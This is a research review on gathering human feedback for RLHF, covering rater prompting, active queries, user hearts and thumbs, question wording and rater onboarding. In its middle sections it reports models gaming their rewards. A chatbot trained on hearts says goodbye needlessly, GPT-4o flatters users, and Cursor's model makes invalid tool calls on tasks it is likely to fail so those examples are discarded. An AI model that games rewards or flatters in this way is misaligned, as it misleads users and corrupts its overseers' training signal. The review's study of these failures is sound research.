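Voluntary feedback also tracked perceived safety better than prompted feedback did. With each step up the study's normalised safety scale, the odds of a thumbs up rose by a factor of about 2.9 in the voluntary group but only 1.07 in the prompted group. Prompted people who had felt unsafe were therefore almost as likely to approve of the robot as those who had felt safe. The size of this difference is very uncertain, with a 95% credible interval of 1.1 to 6.7 for the ratio of the voluntary figure to the prompted one. This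 interval is probably too narrow, because the analysis treats each person's ratings as independent of each other.

Coroiu and colleagues also suggest that voluntary feedback was more sensitive to physical danger, which they measured by how soon the robot would have hit the person. Their estimates don't clearly support this. As the danger rose, a thumbs up became slightly less likely in the prompted group and its likelihood hardly changed in the voluntary group, but both effects could be due to chance.

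The researchers point out two problems with the prompts. Each prompt appeared just as the robot finished a delivery, which may have encouraged people to approve. The wording may also have discouraged criticism, because the robots stopped automatically within a metre of anyone, so the distance was always technically "sufficient". Both groups saw the same wording, so it can't easily explain the gap between them, but the timing could. The experiment is therefore better evidence against prompting people at moments of success than against prompting in general.

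Another four people completed the session without giving any feedback, and the researchers excluded them. They were probably in the voluntary group, since everyone else saw a window prompting them for an answer. If so, voluntary feedback missed the opinions of four of the 27 people in that group.

The participants came from the researchers' institute, which studies AI safety, so many of them may have been experts. The robot didn't learn from the feedback, so the study doesn't show which approach would have trained it better.

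### Asking during a task or afterwards

A prompt can interrupt the rater's work or come after the work is finished. *EgoAsk* (Hu, Zuo and colleagues, 2026) compared these options with 18 participants who put away household objects while wearing smart glasses. The participants taught a robot facts about the objects, such as who owned a cup and where it belonged. Each participant tried volunteering the facts, answering questions while tidying, and answering questions afterwards.

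| Burden, from 1 to 7 | Volunteering | Asked during | Asked afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Working out what the robot still needed to know | 4.67 | 2.72 | 2.87 |
| Having to recall the situation | 3.94 | 3.56 | 5.33 |
| Interruption | 2.52 | 3.20 | 2.28 |
| Overall workload | 3.13 | 3.09 | 3.01 |

The differences in the first two rows were statistically significant, but those in interruption and overall workload were not. Eleven people preferred being asked during the task, five preferred answering afterwards, and two preferred volunteering feedback.

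The study measured how the teaching felt rather than whether the answers were right, and stating a fact is different from judging behaviour. Still, it shows that people giving voluntary feedback have to guess what information the system needs, a drawback that is easy to overlook. It also suggests that questions asked afterwards should come with a replay so that raters don't have to rely on memory.

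### Letting the software choose its questions

Software can save raters' time by asking for feedback only where the answer is likely to be informative, an approach called active learning. For example, it can ask about pairs on which several reward models disagree. In *Active Query Selection for Crowd-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2025), the software waits until the end of each practice run, then asks only about the choices the agent was least certain of.

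*Asking Easy Questions* (Bıyık, Palan and colleagues, 2019) shows why people can't always answer the questions that software picks this way. In its example, a robot has to learn how fast a person wants it to move, somewhere between 0 and 10 metres per second. Asking whether the person prefers 4.9 or 5.1 would cut the range in half if the person could tell the two apart. Volume removal, a popular method at the time, tended to produce such questions. The paper proves that, by this method's measure, showing the rater two identical clips scores as high as any question can.

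Their alternative subtracts the rater's uncertainty from the software's:

value of a question = H(answer) − average of H(answer | *w*)

H(answer) measures the uncertainty in the software's prediction of the rater's answer. The second term is the uncertainty that would remain if the rater's values, *w*, were known exactly, so it represents the rater's own hesitation. CRED uses this formula, written differently, to choose pairs. In the earlier example with two equally likely guesses about the rater's values, H(answer) is 1 bit for both pairs. Subtracting the rater's hesitation, which is 0.29 bits for the clear pair and 0.97 for the unclear one, leaves 0.71 and 0.03 bits. Software that used only H(answer) would rate the two pairs equally.

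Bıyık and colleagues tested this with 15 people in two simulations and 12 people watching a real robot. Each person answered 15 questions from each method in mixed order, and found the questions from the new method easier. In the simulations, people also preferred the behaviour that method produced.

*CLARIFY* (2025) gives a sense of how much hard questions can reduce label accuracy and training performance. On a walking task, label accuracy was 67% for pairs chosen by disagreement between reward models and 87% for pairs chosen to be clear. By the measure used earlier for A-or-B answers, these accuracies give 0.08 and 0.44 bits per answer. Robots trained on the clearer pairs scored 421 on average, compared with 266. The test was small, with three runs of 100 labels for each method. With a simulated rater, however, always picking the clearest pairs made training worse, probably because the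 pairs were too similar to one another.

Some researchers still argue for asking about near-ties. *Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning* (2026) bases its method on the idea that these pairs are the most ambiguous and therefore the most informative. The Bradley-Terry model partly supports this. If *p* is the chance that the rater picks A, the information an answer gives about the size of the reward gap is proportional to *p*(1 − *p*), which is 0.25 when *p* is 50% and about 0.05 when *p* is 95%.

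Which view is right depends on how raters choose when they can barely see a difference between two items. If they still pick the better item slightly more than half the time, as the formula assumes, collecting many ratings will reveal a small difference in quality. If they fall back on a habit, such as choosing the longer answer, more questions will only reinforce the bias. With non-experts, it is safer to ask about pairs that are visibly different and to include a "can't tell" button.

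The same calculation can determine when the software stops asking questions. Bıyık and colleagues weigh the value of each question against what it demands of the rater, such as time, and stop when even the best question isn't worth asking. They prove that this rule is optimal when no later question can be worth more than the best one available now. For example, if a designer requires at least 0.1 bits of information from a ten-second question, the software stops when the best one left offers 0.08. During live training, the policy keeps producing new behaviour that may be worth asking about, so the software should pause and check again later.

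### Hearts and thumbs from people using a product

Users of chat products volunteer a great deal of feedback, but on only a tiny share of answers. In *Reading Between the Lines* (2025), 372 users of a coding assistant rated about 200 of 36,000 turns, or 0.6%. Users of Meta's chatbot gave a heart to about 0.1% of messages.

Han, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, trained a language model on those hearts. They argue that paid annotators who follow a rulebook may not want what ordinary users want. Their reward model learned from a million messages, 10% of them with hearts, to predict whether a message would get one. They then trained versions of the chatbot that gave this prediction different weights alongside rewards for helpfulness and safety, and tested each on at least a million prompts from real users:

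| Weight on hearts | Change in hearts | Change in helpfulness score | Replies containing "bye" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | – | 0.72% |
| 0.1 | +9.7% | −4% | 2.0% |
| 0.3 | +28% | −16% | 2.8% |

Users often give a heart at the end of a friendly conversation, so messages containing "bye" were twice as likely as average to receive one. The model trained with the highest weight on hearts sometimes said goodbye repeatedly and for no reason. Both versions trained on hearts also asked about half as many follow-up questions. The 28% increase in hearts amounts to only 28 extra hearts per 100,000 messages.

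The hearts were more useful for testing than for training. Across ten earlier versions of the chatbot, the reward model's average score had a 0.95 correlation with the change in how often real users gave hearts. But this only shows that the model can predict hearts, and Han and colleagues warn against using it without separate checks for qualities such as helpfulness and accuracy.

### The GPT-4o update

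In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT. The update made the model flatter users, validate their doubts, fuel their anger and encourage impulsive actions. OpenAI began withdrawing the update on 28 April, three days after the rollout finished.

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the update had added a reward based on users' thumbs up and thumbs down. The company believes that this and other changes weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting flattery. It also believes that user feedback probably made the problem worse, because people can favour agreeable answers. OpenAI calls this an early assessment and names other possible causes, including the model's memory of past conversations, so the episode does not isolate the effect of the thumbs ratings.

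OpenAI's reasons for releasing the update anyway are clearer. The update did well in automated tests and in a trial with a small number of users. Some expert testers said that the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off, but the company gave more weight to the users' positive response. Trials with users measure thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which answers users choose and how much people use the product. A model that has learned in training to please people in the moment will look better in such a trial, because that is what the trial measures. OpenAI's release checks also included no test for flattery.

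In *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI said it had focused too much on short-term feedback and would give more weight to long-term satisfaction. It later added tests for flattery and said that problems with a model's behaviour could now block a release, even when user trials look good.

### How missing feedback becomes an incentive

When most answers get no reaction, how the software treats them can matter as much as the reactions. *CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) describes Meta's work on chatbot characters for Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. Users often gave no thumbs up to a clarifying question but gave one to the full answer that came later. A model trained to predict thumbs up therefore scored long answers above useful questions. The researchers used such predictions only to help choose which sample answers to train on, not directly as a reward in reinforcement learning,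 and relied mainly on trained annotators.

*Improving Composer through real-time RL*, by Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, describes how the coding company Cursor trains a model on programmers' responses to its work and can release a new version every five hours. Part of the reward came from the edits the model made to people's code. The model could not be penalized for code it didn't write, so it began asking clarifying questions to avoid risky edits. Cursor also used to discard any example in which the model made an invalid request to a software tool, and the model started making invalid requests on tasks it was likely to fail. Cursor fixed this second problem by counting those requests as failures.

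The lack of a reaction made clarifying questions look bad at Meta and safe at Cursor. A designer can look for this kind of problem before training by listing everything the system can do that would get no feedback and checking what reward each action would receive.

Time limits need the same check. RLinf's *A First Look at the “Last Mile” of Agent Deployment* describes a code-completion tool that records a rejection if the user doesn't press Tab within 10 seconds, so someone who takes 11 seconds to read a long suggestion rejects it without meaning to.

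Users' written complaints contain more information than a thumbs down, but the evidence on training with them is mixed. Liu, Zhang and Choi (2025), in *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues*, found that using the content of users' follow-up messages improved results on short questions but not on longer, more complex ones. *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect* (2026) argues that standard evaluations hide the benefit because they reward general changes in style more than fixes to the problems users complained about. It reports that problems raised in real conversations were resolved 16% to 27% more often with the feedback. A developer who trains a model on complaints should therefore test whether its new answers fix the problems users raised.

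### Mixing prompted and voluntary feedback

No study has tested a complete mixture on non-experts, so this procedure combines the evidence above with some judgement calls:

1. **Prompt people about random moments.** The software picks a moment at random, waits for a pause in the rater's work and then shows a replay with the question. This avoids asking only about successes, and a "later" button helps people who don't want to be interrupted.
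2. **Keep a feedback button on the screen.** Raters can then report a fault that the random prompts would miss.
3. **Add questions chosen by the software.** Once the reward model has learned from some random answers, the software can use part of the prompts for behaviour it is unsure about and a person can judge.
4. **Record where each response came from.** Questions chosen for uncertainty over-represent confusing behaviour, and voluntary feedback may over-represent faults, so only the random answers show how well the agent is doing overall.
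5. **Use the random answers to weight the voluntary ones.** In the example of 1,000 moves, random prompts would show that about 100 were bad. The 30 voluntary criticisms then count 100/30, or 3.3 times each, and the 45 pieces of praise count 900/45, or 20 times each. This restores the right balance, but it can't fix a case where people report only the worst faults.
6. **Judge the result by something else.** If thumbs are part of the reward, the final check needs a measure that doesn't depend on them.

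When raters are also doing another task, designers can start with about one prompt every 100 seconds. Coroiu and colleagues prompted people nine times in at most 15 minutes, and this did not measurably add to their workload. Hu and colleagues asked at most three questions about each object and gave people a ten-minute rest after each round. Both teams fixed these numbers in advance and did not test alternatives, so other numbers may work better. Raters whose only job is to compare clips can work much faster, but they still need breaks.

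A pilot can show when to schedule those breaks. In the pilot, a few people work longer than planned while the software records how long they take to answer, how often they repeat the same answer and how many faults they report without being prompted. The break should come before these measures start to change.

A drop in voluntary reports can mean that the rater is tired or that the agent has improved, and the random prompts help show which. If the prompts still turn up as many faults as before, the rater has probably stopped looking for faults and needs a rest. If the prompts turn up fewer faults and the rater still takes time over each answer, the agent has probably improved, and the software can prompt less often.

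## Wording the question and teaching the standard of judgement

Two raters may want the same thing from a robot and still disagree about which clip is better, because one judges what happened during the clip and the other judges what it was likely to lead to. A training method has to assume that raters do one or the other. The Bradley-Terry formula converts the difference between two clips' totals into the probability that a rater prefers one of them, but it doesn't specify what the totals measure. If the method makes the wrong assumption, the reward model will learn the wrong values even from honest, careful answers.

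### Total reward and regret

Most methods assume that raters compare the total reward earned within each segment, also called the partial return. The main alternative is regret, which W. Bradley Knox and colleagues proposed as a preference model in 2022. Regret measures how far the agent's choices fell short of the best available ones:

regret = best score from the start − (score in the segment + best score from the end)

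*Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues, 2025) compares the two rules using a delivery vehicle on a grid. Each move costs 1 point, a coin gives 1 and the goal gives 50. Suppose the vehicle can collect each coin only once and starts five moves from the goal, so its best possible score is 45. In one segment it makes three moves away from the goal and collects two coins. In the other it makes three moves towards the goal.

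| | Away, with two coins | Towards the goal |
|---|---|---|
| Score in the segment | −1 | −3 |
| Moves still needed | 8 | 2 |
| Best score from the end | 42 | 48 |
| Best possible final score | 41 | 45 |
| Regret | 4 | 0 |

The coin segment is 2 points better by total reward, so the Bradley-Terry formula gives an 88% chance that a rater picks it. It is 4 points worse by regret, which gives a 2% chance.

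Suppose a rater who cares about the delivery picks the segment that heads for the goal, but the training method assumes the rater chose by total reward. Both segments contain three moves and neither reaches the goal, so their rewards differ only in coins. A reward model that scores only moves, coins and arrivals can fit this choice only by giving coins a negative value. The vehicle may then learn to steer around coins on its way, although the rater doesn't mind them.

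The two rules agree when both segments start in the same place and run to the end of the task, and chance plays no part in the outcome. A designer can therefore avoid the problem by showing whole attempts, but this makes credit assignment harder. Raters usually see a chatbot's complete answer, but they may also be shown a half-finished chain of reasoning. *A Regret Minimization Framework on Preference Learning in Large Language Models* (2026) argues that people judge unfinished work by imagining how it will continue, and that their preference can reverse if they expect it to go wrong.

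### What raters believe about the agent

Judging by regret requires a rater to know or estimate the best score the agent could still get. *SP3O* (2026) proposes a rule between total reward and regret that assumes less of this knowledge.

Raters may also doubt that the agent will act optimally. *A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF* (Dandekar, Deshmukh and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a car that can take a short road along a cliff or a long road away from it. The short road is better for a perfect driver but worse for a clumsy one. The paper's preference model replaces the best possible future with the future the rater expects from this particular agent.

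Dandekar and colleagues tested whether such beliefs matter by showing some people a video of a simulated car driving well and others a video of it crashing. A third group saw no video. Everyone then compared 15 pairs of clips, each with a faster drive and a more cautious one. People who had seen the crash favoured caution more than people who had seen good driving (p = 0.015), though the effect was small and neither group differed significantly from the no-video group. The researchers recruited 259 people, removed 113 who failed quality checks and analysed 46 per group, using only answers given with extreme confidence. The result shows that one video can shift answers to an unchanged question, but not how much it would shift the answers of hesitant raters.

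*Humans are not Boltzmann Distributions* (Lindner and El-Assady, 2022) argues more generally that the usual models of feedback are too simple, because feedback depends on the person and the context and changes over time. Designers can use a better formula, which would narrow the gap between the model and real raters but not close it, or they can change how raters answer.

### Fitting the answers to the formula

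Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues tried this in three experiments and added two follow-ups in a revised version published in 2026. Crowdworkers first learned the scoring by driving the vehicle themselves. They then compared pairs of paths, most of them three moves long. Each experiment compared a control group with groups that the researchers steered towards particular rules. Because the researchers had set the scoring, they knew which path each rule favoured and could count how many answers matched it:

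| What changed | People per group | Match with total reward | Match with regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number shown on screen | 50–65 | 48.6% → 75.3% | 55.9% → 75.8% |
| Rule taught beforehand | 10 | 53.7% → 75.5% | 68.8% → 75.4% |
| Rule taught, then a new task | 10 | 60.0% → 86.3% | 72.9% → 72.6% |
| Question only | 9 | 54.8% → 65.2% | 69.9% → 68.7% |

The first figure in each cell comes from the control group and the second from the group steered towards that rule. In all four rows, the control group's answers in this grid world matched regret better than total reward, the rule that most training methods assume. This agrees with Knox's 2022 study, which *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) cites as its reason for not using total reward to simulate human answers.

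### Showing the number on screen

In the first experiment, one group saw each path's score and another saw its regret, labeled "opportunity cost". Everyone answered "Which shows better behavior?" for 35 to 50 pairs. Nobody told them to use the numbers, but the share of choices that matched total reward rose by 27 percentage points, and the share that matched regret rose by 20.

The researchers then trained reward models on the answers and counted how often the resulting vehicle's driving scored above 0.9, where 1 is the best possible score. For both rules, this happened more often with the steered group's answers than with the control group's, except with the largest training set for total reward, where the two groups were level.

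Part of this improvement may come from the choice of pairs. Pairs in which one vehicle finished its run early are especially useful for learning the reward. They made up 46% of the pairs for the group that saw scores and 41% for the group that saw regret, but only 21% for the control group.

A real tool can't display the true score, because nobody knows it. The experiment tested how easily people can be influenced, and they were influenced a good deal. But the robot-arm study by Cao and colleagues showed that a displayed number doesn't determine every answer.

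### Teaching the rule

The second experiment used a method that a real project could copy. The researchers taught one group to judge by "score so far" (total reward) and another by "biggest possible final score". The second is equivalent to regret when both paths start in the same place, and it is easier to explain. The lesson had six steps:

1. Participants learned how to calculate the quantity and practised on example paths, with feedback.
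2. They compared six pairs without guidance.
3. They learned that the better path was always the one with the higher quantity, and saw a worked example.
4. They compared six more pairs, and the screen explained the right answer each time.
5. They learned how not to judge. The total-reward group, for example, was not to choose a path because it might lead to a higher score later.
6. They compared a last six pairs with feedback before the real ones began.

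The practice pairs included cases where the two rules disagreed. These cases are essential because a rater following the wrong rule can still get all the other pairs right. The researchers set pay at $15 an hour, and the amounts paid suggest that the session took about 30 minutes with the lesson and 15 without it.

After the lesson, about 75% of answers matched the rule in both groups. During the real comparisons, however, the total-reward group answered "which path has the highest score so far?" while the control group answered "Which path do you prefer?", so the experiment measures the combined effect of the lesson and the question. The researchers also removed 19 of the 49 people they recruited, mostly for misunderstanding the task. Only one of those 19 was in the regret group, so the groups may have differed in more than the rule they learned.

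When training assumed regret, rewards learned from the regret group's answers produced near-optimal driving more often than those learned from the control group's. But when training assumed total reward, the total-reward group's answers led to comparatively poor results, even though they matched that rule well.

The likely cause was the choice of pairs. Suppose a reward model wrongly gives the vehicle 1 point for each move instead of taking 1 away. Every three-move path then scores 6 points too high, so the gap between any two of them stays the same and the model predicts the answers as well as before. But a vehicle trained on that reward earns the most by never reaching the goal. Only pairs of paths with different lengths can reveal the mistake, and this experiment had too few in which one vehicle reached the goal early. When the researchers added 50 simulated answers about such pairs, near-optimal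 driving became more common. A designer who teaches raters to judge by total reward therefore also has to show them some clips in which the agent finishes early.

With larger training sets, the regret group's answers gave the best results even when the training formula assumed that raters judged by total reward. This may be specific to the task, but it suggests that teaching raters the standard the formula assumes is not always the best choice.

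### Using the rule in a new task

A rule would be more useful if raters could learn it once, in a simple game with a known score, and then apply it to tasks with no known score. In a follow-up, participants learned a rule with the delivery vehicle and then rated paths in a space game with different scoring, where a gold nugget added 3 points and crossing an asteroid field subtracted 15.

Total-reward training transferred well, raising the match from 60% to 86%, but regret training did not transfer at all. The regret group agreed with its rule more than the total-reward group did (6.6 against 4.8 on a scale from 1 to 7), so reluctance doesn't explain the failure. But its members found it harder to stay focused (2.4 against 1.2, where 7 is very difficult) and rated themselves less skilled at working out the quantity (4.6 against 6.0). Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues suggest that learning two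 games and a difficult rule in one session tired people out.

The fatigue explanation is plausible but untested. A designer could test it by teaching the rule on one day and collecting ratings on the next. The control group also already matched regret 73% of the time, which left less room for improvement. Even the successful transfer does not show that a lesson with a toy vehicle would help people judge a real robot, because the new game closely resembled the old one and its players still knew the scoring.

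### Changing only the question

The cheapest intervention is to reword the question. Three groups of nine people judged the same pairs with different questions:

- **Control:** "Which path do you prefer?"
- **Total reward:** "Which path has better immediate outcomes?"
- **Regret:** "Which path reflects better decision-making?"

Asking about immediate outcomes significantly increased the agreement between raters' answers and total reward, by about 10 points. Asking about decision-making had no significant effect on agreement with regret. When training assumed the intended rule, both questions led to near-optimal driving more often than the control question did. This improvement is puzzling for the decision-making question, which had hardly changed raters' answers, and may be due to chance.

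The evidence is weaker than 450 comparisons per group would normally provide. The significance tests treat each comparison as a separate observation, but only nine people in each group supplied them, so one person's habits affect 50 answers. The researchers also excluded 33 of their 60 recruits for not meeting the study's standard, so the result applies only to people who understood the game.

The researchers chose the wordings by voting among themselves. Their shortlist included two untested questions that might work better: "Which path would be better if the task ended after the path?" and "Which path is more likely to be taken by an expert?" The first makes it explicit that the rater should ignore the future, whereas a rater asked about "immediate outcomes" has to infer this.

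In a second follow-up, a question written for one rule moved answers toward another. The researchers added chance to the vehicle's moves, which separates regret from a third rule, the change in expected return. Suppose the vehicle makes a sensible turn but skids into a worse position. Regret depends only on the choice, so the skid doesn't affect it. The change in expected return compares the vehicle's prospects before and after the move, so the skid lowers it. The researchers wrote a question for each rule. Neither brought answers significantly closer to its own rule, but the question for the change in expected return brought them significantly closer to regret. Checking answers only against the intended rule would have missed this effect.

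### Does this distort what people value?

These interventions change people's answers to suit an algorithm, which could corrupt the preferences that RLHF is supposed to learn. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues reply that the interventions don't change a person's values, only how the person uses them to compare two segments. Someone who wants the parcel delivered can still truthfully say which path has the higher score so far. That answer is useful as long as the training method treats it as an answer to that question.

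The results also suggest that the interventions did more than teach people the scoring better. Participants had to pass a test on the scoring, and each group steered toward a rule fitted that rule better than the other groups did. If the interventions had only improved knowledge of the scoring, one group should have fitted both rules best.

The first reply is sound for a task like this one, but the experiments can't confirm it, because the researchers gave everyone the values to apply and no participant had personal views about coins that the lesson could have altered. The results also suggest that some participants doubted the rule they learned. When asked how often they agreed that the path with the higher score so far was better, the people who had learned this rule averaged only 4.2 out of 7, compared with 6.3 for those who had learned regret. The people taught the score rule followed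 it anyway. In a real project, raters who comply with a standard they half reject would produce consistent data, and their doubts couldn't be detected from it.

Values are harder to separate from their expression in text. If the instructions define a "harmless" answer as one that refuses to discuss drugs, they supply both the value and the way to express it. Whether that is acceptable depends on the raters' role. *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* distinguishes raters who extend the designer's judgement, raters who provide evidence, and raters who have the authority to decide. It recommends splitting the work into dimensions and choosing a role for each. For example, a developer could teach raters exactly what counts as following a requested format but let them decide whether a joke is offensive.

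Dandekar and colleagues make a similar distinction for videos of the agent. Showing raters a representative sample of its behaviour corrects their beliefs, but hiding its failures to obtain the desired labels is manipulation.

### The question as a survey item

D'Alonzo, Kreuter and Booth (2026), in *Helpful, Harmless, Honest?*, argue that collecting preferences is a form of survey research because it elicits, filters and combines people's judgements. They find that current practice falls short of survey standards in construct validity (whether a question measures what it is meant to), in defining the population that the raters represent, and in combining and interpreting the answers. Booth also worked on the experiments with the delivery vehicle, so the two approaches are less opposed than they look. The experiments concern whether the answers fit the algorithm, while the survey approach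 concerns whether the developer interprets them correctly.

Survey researchers have known for decades how much wording affects answers. Ghafouri and colleagues cite the finding that people choose differently when a treatment has a "90% survival rate" than when it has a "10% mortality rate", although the two are identical. They also note that adding a "don't know" option changes answers dramatically, because many people without an opinion will otherwise give one to be cooperative.

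The word "helpful" is an example of a badly defined construct, because one rater may take it to mean informative, another emotionally supportive and a third practical. Each rater can be self-consistent, so repeating questions won't reveal the problem. A majority vote won't solve it either, because the vote combines answers to three different questions. The developer may even mistake the disagreement for a difference in values and train a personalised model for each group, when a clearer question would have been enough.

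D'Alonzo and colleagues also compare RLHF to content moderation, because it determines what a model may produce. On this view, the instructions that tell raters what "good" means are also rules for the product's users, who usually can't read them. The researchers examined OpenAI's public documents from 2017 onwards and concluded that developers disclose too little for outsiders to evaluate whose standards a system follows. A team can at least publish its exact question and instructions, along with a description of the raters.

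### Drafting and piloting a question

No study has tested a full set of rules for writing these questions, so the following advice extends the evidence with some judgement calls.

The first step is to find out what the training method assumes about how raters judge. If it adds up rewards within the clip, the question should tell raters to ignore what might happen next. If it assumes regret, the question should ask about the agent's choices and say whether to imagine an expert or this agent continuing after the clip. A question such as "Which is better?" leaves raters to decide for themselves what to judge.

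Each question should be concrete and cover one quality. "Which answer is more helpful and accurate?" has no right response when one answer is friendlier and the other is correct. "Which answer has fewer factual mistakes?" is narrower, and the tool can ask about tone separately. The wording also shouldn't suggest an answer, as "sufficient distance" may have done in the virtual-reality study. Raters need separate buttons for "about the same" and "can't tell", because only a tie is evidence about the two items.

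A pilot can then compare two or three versions:

1. Ask about five people to explain each question in their own words and talk through a few pairs. If their explanations differ, rewrite the question before measuring anything.
2. Build a set of pairs on which the possible rules disagree, like the two vehicle paths. For text, one answer could be friendly but wrong and the other curt but right. Include some easy pairs to check that people understand the task.
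3. Assign each person one wording at random, and give every group the same pairs in random order.
4. Count how many answers match each rule, including the rules that nobody intended.
5. Ask people afterwards how often they agreed with the standard. If agreement is low, consider a different training method before teaching the standard harder.
6. Train a small reward model on the answers and look at the behaviour it produces, since answers can fit a rule well and still lack the pairs needed to learn from it.

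The pilot needs more people than most of these experiments had. An 80% chance of detecting a rise from 55% to 65% in how often answers match a rule requires about 370 independent answers per wording. But one person's answers are not independent of each other, and if each person judges 50 pairs with a correlation of only 0.05 between their own answers, the requirement rises to about 1,280 answers, or 26 people per wording. At the $3.75 per person that Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues paid for the short session, this would cost about $100 per wording, before replacing anyone who fails the comprehension check.

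The wording should stay fixed once collection begins. If it has to change, the tool should store the version of the question with every answer, so that the developer can tell the effect of new wording from a change in the agent or the raters.

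## Selecting, instructing and practising with new raters

Even a well-worded question leaves new raters with a lot to learn. They have to recognise a collision or a false claim when they see one, know which of two faults is worse and find the right button. Onboarding teaches them this before their answers count. In order, the developer should:

1. Decide what raters must already know.
2. Screen people for that knowledge.
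3. Explain the task and the standard for judging it.
4. Show good and bad examples.
5. Give raters practice items and correct their mistakes.
6. Test them on new items without corrections.
7. Admit those who pass.

Research on these steps is thin, partly because few studies use non-experts. Muslimani and Taylor (2024), in *Leveraging Sub-Optimal Data for Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning*, surveyed 45 studies of learning from preferences, excluding work on language models. Fewer than half had tested their methods on anyone but their own authors, and only 41% of those, about nine studies, included non-experts. Much of the available detail comes from AI companies, which described how they prepared raters but rarely tested whether the preparation worked.

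### Deciding what raters must know

Raters can pick up some knowledge in minutes. Christiano and colleagues asked theirs to play each Atari game for five minutes first, explaining in the instructions that short clips often don't show what a game is about. Yuan, Hao and colleagues (2024), in *Uni-RLHF*, used similar games and asked for at least ten minutes of play. They had about 100 crowdworkers aged 18 to 45, none with experience of robotics or reinforcement learning. Other knowledge, such as how to judge whether a legal answer is correct, takes years to acquire, so the developer has to recruit people who already have it.

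The developer should also check that raters can see everything the standard mentions. In the *Uni-RLHF* instructions for a walking robot, the goal is to travel far "while minimizing energy costs", but a video doesn't show how much energy the robot uses. Christiano and colleagues avoided this problem by removing a penalty for force from the usual reward for their robots.

### Screening

*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022) describes how OpenAI chose about 40 contractors to rate answers for InstructGPT, the forerunner of ChatGPT. Candidates faced four tests:

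| Test | Approximate cutoff |
|---|---|
| Flag text that could provoke strong negative feelings | 75% agreement with the researchers |
| Rank several answers to the same prompt | 75% agreement with the researchers |
| Write answers to sensitive prompts | Average score of 6 out of 7 |
| Name the topics and cultural groups for which they could identify sensitive speech | None |

OpenAI used the fourth test because it wanted a team that could recognise what would offend many groups, but it couldn't legally hire by demographics. It relied on its own judgement for the final selection.

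A cutoff of 75% is stricter than it sounds, because the researchers in OpenAI's earlier work on summaries agreed with one another only 73% of the time. A developer should have a few colleagues take the test before setting a cutoff, since a score they can't reach is too high for other raters.

OpenAI hired a second group from the same suppliers without screening them. They agreed with one another 77.3% of the time, against 72.6% for the screened group. The comparison wasn't a randomised test of screening, and screening was meant to find people who noticed harm rather than to increase agreement. A team chosen to cover many topics and cultures might well disagree more. Still, a demanding entrance test may not produce more uniform data.

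*Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022) describes a lighter approach. Anthropic invited experienced Mechanical Turk workers in the US to chat with its models and choose the better of two replies at each turn. About 20 workers produced roughly 80% of the early data. The researchers reviewed these workers by reading a few of their chats, which was easier than checking hundreds of choices. They kept the workers who wrote with the most sophistication and variety, on the theory that good writers would also be good judges.

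The researchers later compared their own choices with the crowdworkers' on about 320 pairs and found 63% agreement, which they called poor. This gives the theory little support but doesn't refute it, because the workers had also received very little guidance on what to prefer. Anthropic's workers had to write to keep a conversation going. For a job that consists only of comparing clips, a writing test would exclude good raters for no reason, and a small sample of the job is a better screen.

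### Writing the instructions

Christiano and colleagues told their contractors to choose the clip "in which better things happen" and to judge only events they saw in it. This restriction suits a training method that adds up the reward within each clip. A short guide to each task defined "better". For Hopper, a one-legged robot, the first priority was for its centre to move to the right, and moving left was worse than not moving. If the clips were roughly tied on this, contractors were to choose the one in which the robot's centre was higher. The guide also explained which joint to treat as the centre.

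The instructions covered several cases on which raters might have disagreed. If a game character had died before the clip began, raters were to treat its play as average, but if the clip showed it dying, they were to treat that as definitely bad. They were to ignore how many lives it had left and which level it had reached. They were to choose "tie" when the clips looked about the same and "can't tell" when they were truly confused. The paper describes no screening test or pass mark, so the researchers had to rely mostly on the instructions to keep ratings consistent.

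One sentence of instructions can change the reward that the system learns. In the Reacher task, a robot arm has to keep its tip close to a red dot. The instructions told raters that being near for a while and then far was worse than staying at a middling distance. Suppose one arm spends half the clip at the dot and half 2 cm away, while another stays 1 cm away throughout. Their average distances are the same, so a rater without the instructions might call it a tie. A rater who follows the instructions prefers the second arm, and the reward model learns that being 2 cm away is more than twice as bad as being 1 cm away.

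OpenAI's instructions for InstructGPT were longer, because one text may be better than another in many ways. They defined "helpful", "truthful" and "harmless", with examples of each, and explained how to weigh them against each other. In the version for final evaluations, truthfulness and harmlessness usually mattered more than helpfulness. Raters were to put helpfulness first only if one answer was much more helpful, only slightly less truthful or harmless, and not about a high-stakes subject such as medicine or law.

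OpenAI had set different priorities when the same project collected its training data, telling raters to put helpfulness first. It also stopped asking whether an answer was "potentially harmful", because raters had to speculate about how someone might use it, and instead asked about visible features such as violent content. Changes like these are normal as a team learns what it wants to measure, but data pooled across them will contain answers to different questions.

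All 19 InstructGPT contractors who answered a voluntary survey said the instructions had made their task clear, but the project's screened raters disagreed with one another on more than a quarter of comparisons. Two raters can both find a phrase such as "much more helpful" clear and interpret it differently, so asking raters whether they understand the instructions can't replace testing whether they do.

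### One rule at a time

*Improving alignment of dialogue agents via targeted human judgements* (2022) describes how DeepMind avoided long instructions by splitting the standard for its chatbot Sparrow into 23 short rules, each understandable on its own. One was "Do not make statements which are threatening." Another banned financial advice but allowed general questions about investment. The researchers preferred specific rules because people interpret broad terms such as "toxicity" differently.

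Each participant saw one rule, tried to make the chatbot break it and then reported whether it had. Before starting, they clicked through an interactive tutorial, and comprehension checks helped catch misunderstandings. Participants could skip any rule or task that upset them without penalty.

A rater who has to remember only one rule can learn the job quickly, but their answer covers only that rule. A rater checking for threats, for example, wouldn't record that the chatbot gave medical advice. Checking one conversation against all 23 rules would take 23 judgements. DeepMind reduced this problem by training a single model on all the answers to predict whether a conversation broke any given rule. It also had raters choose the best of several replies in a separate task, because a reply can obey every rule and still be unhelpful.

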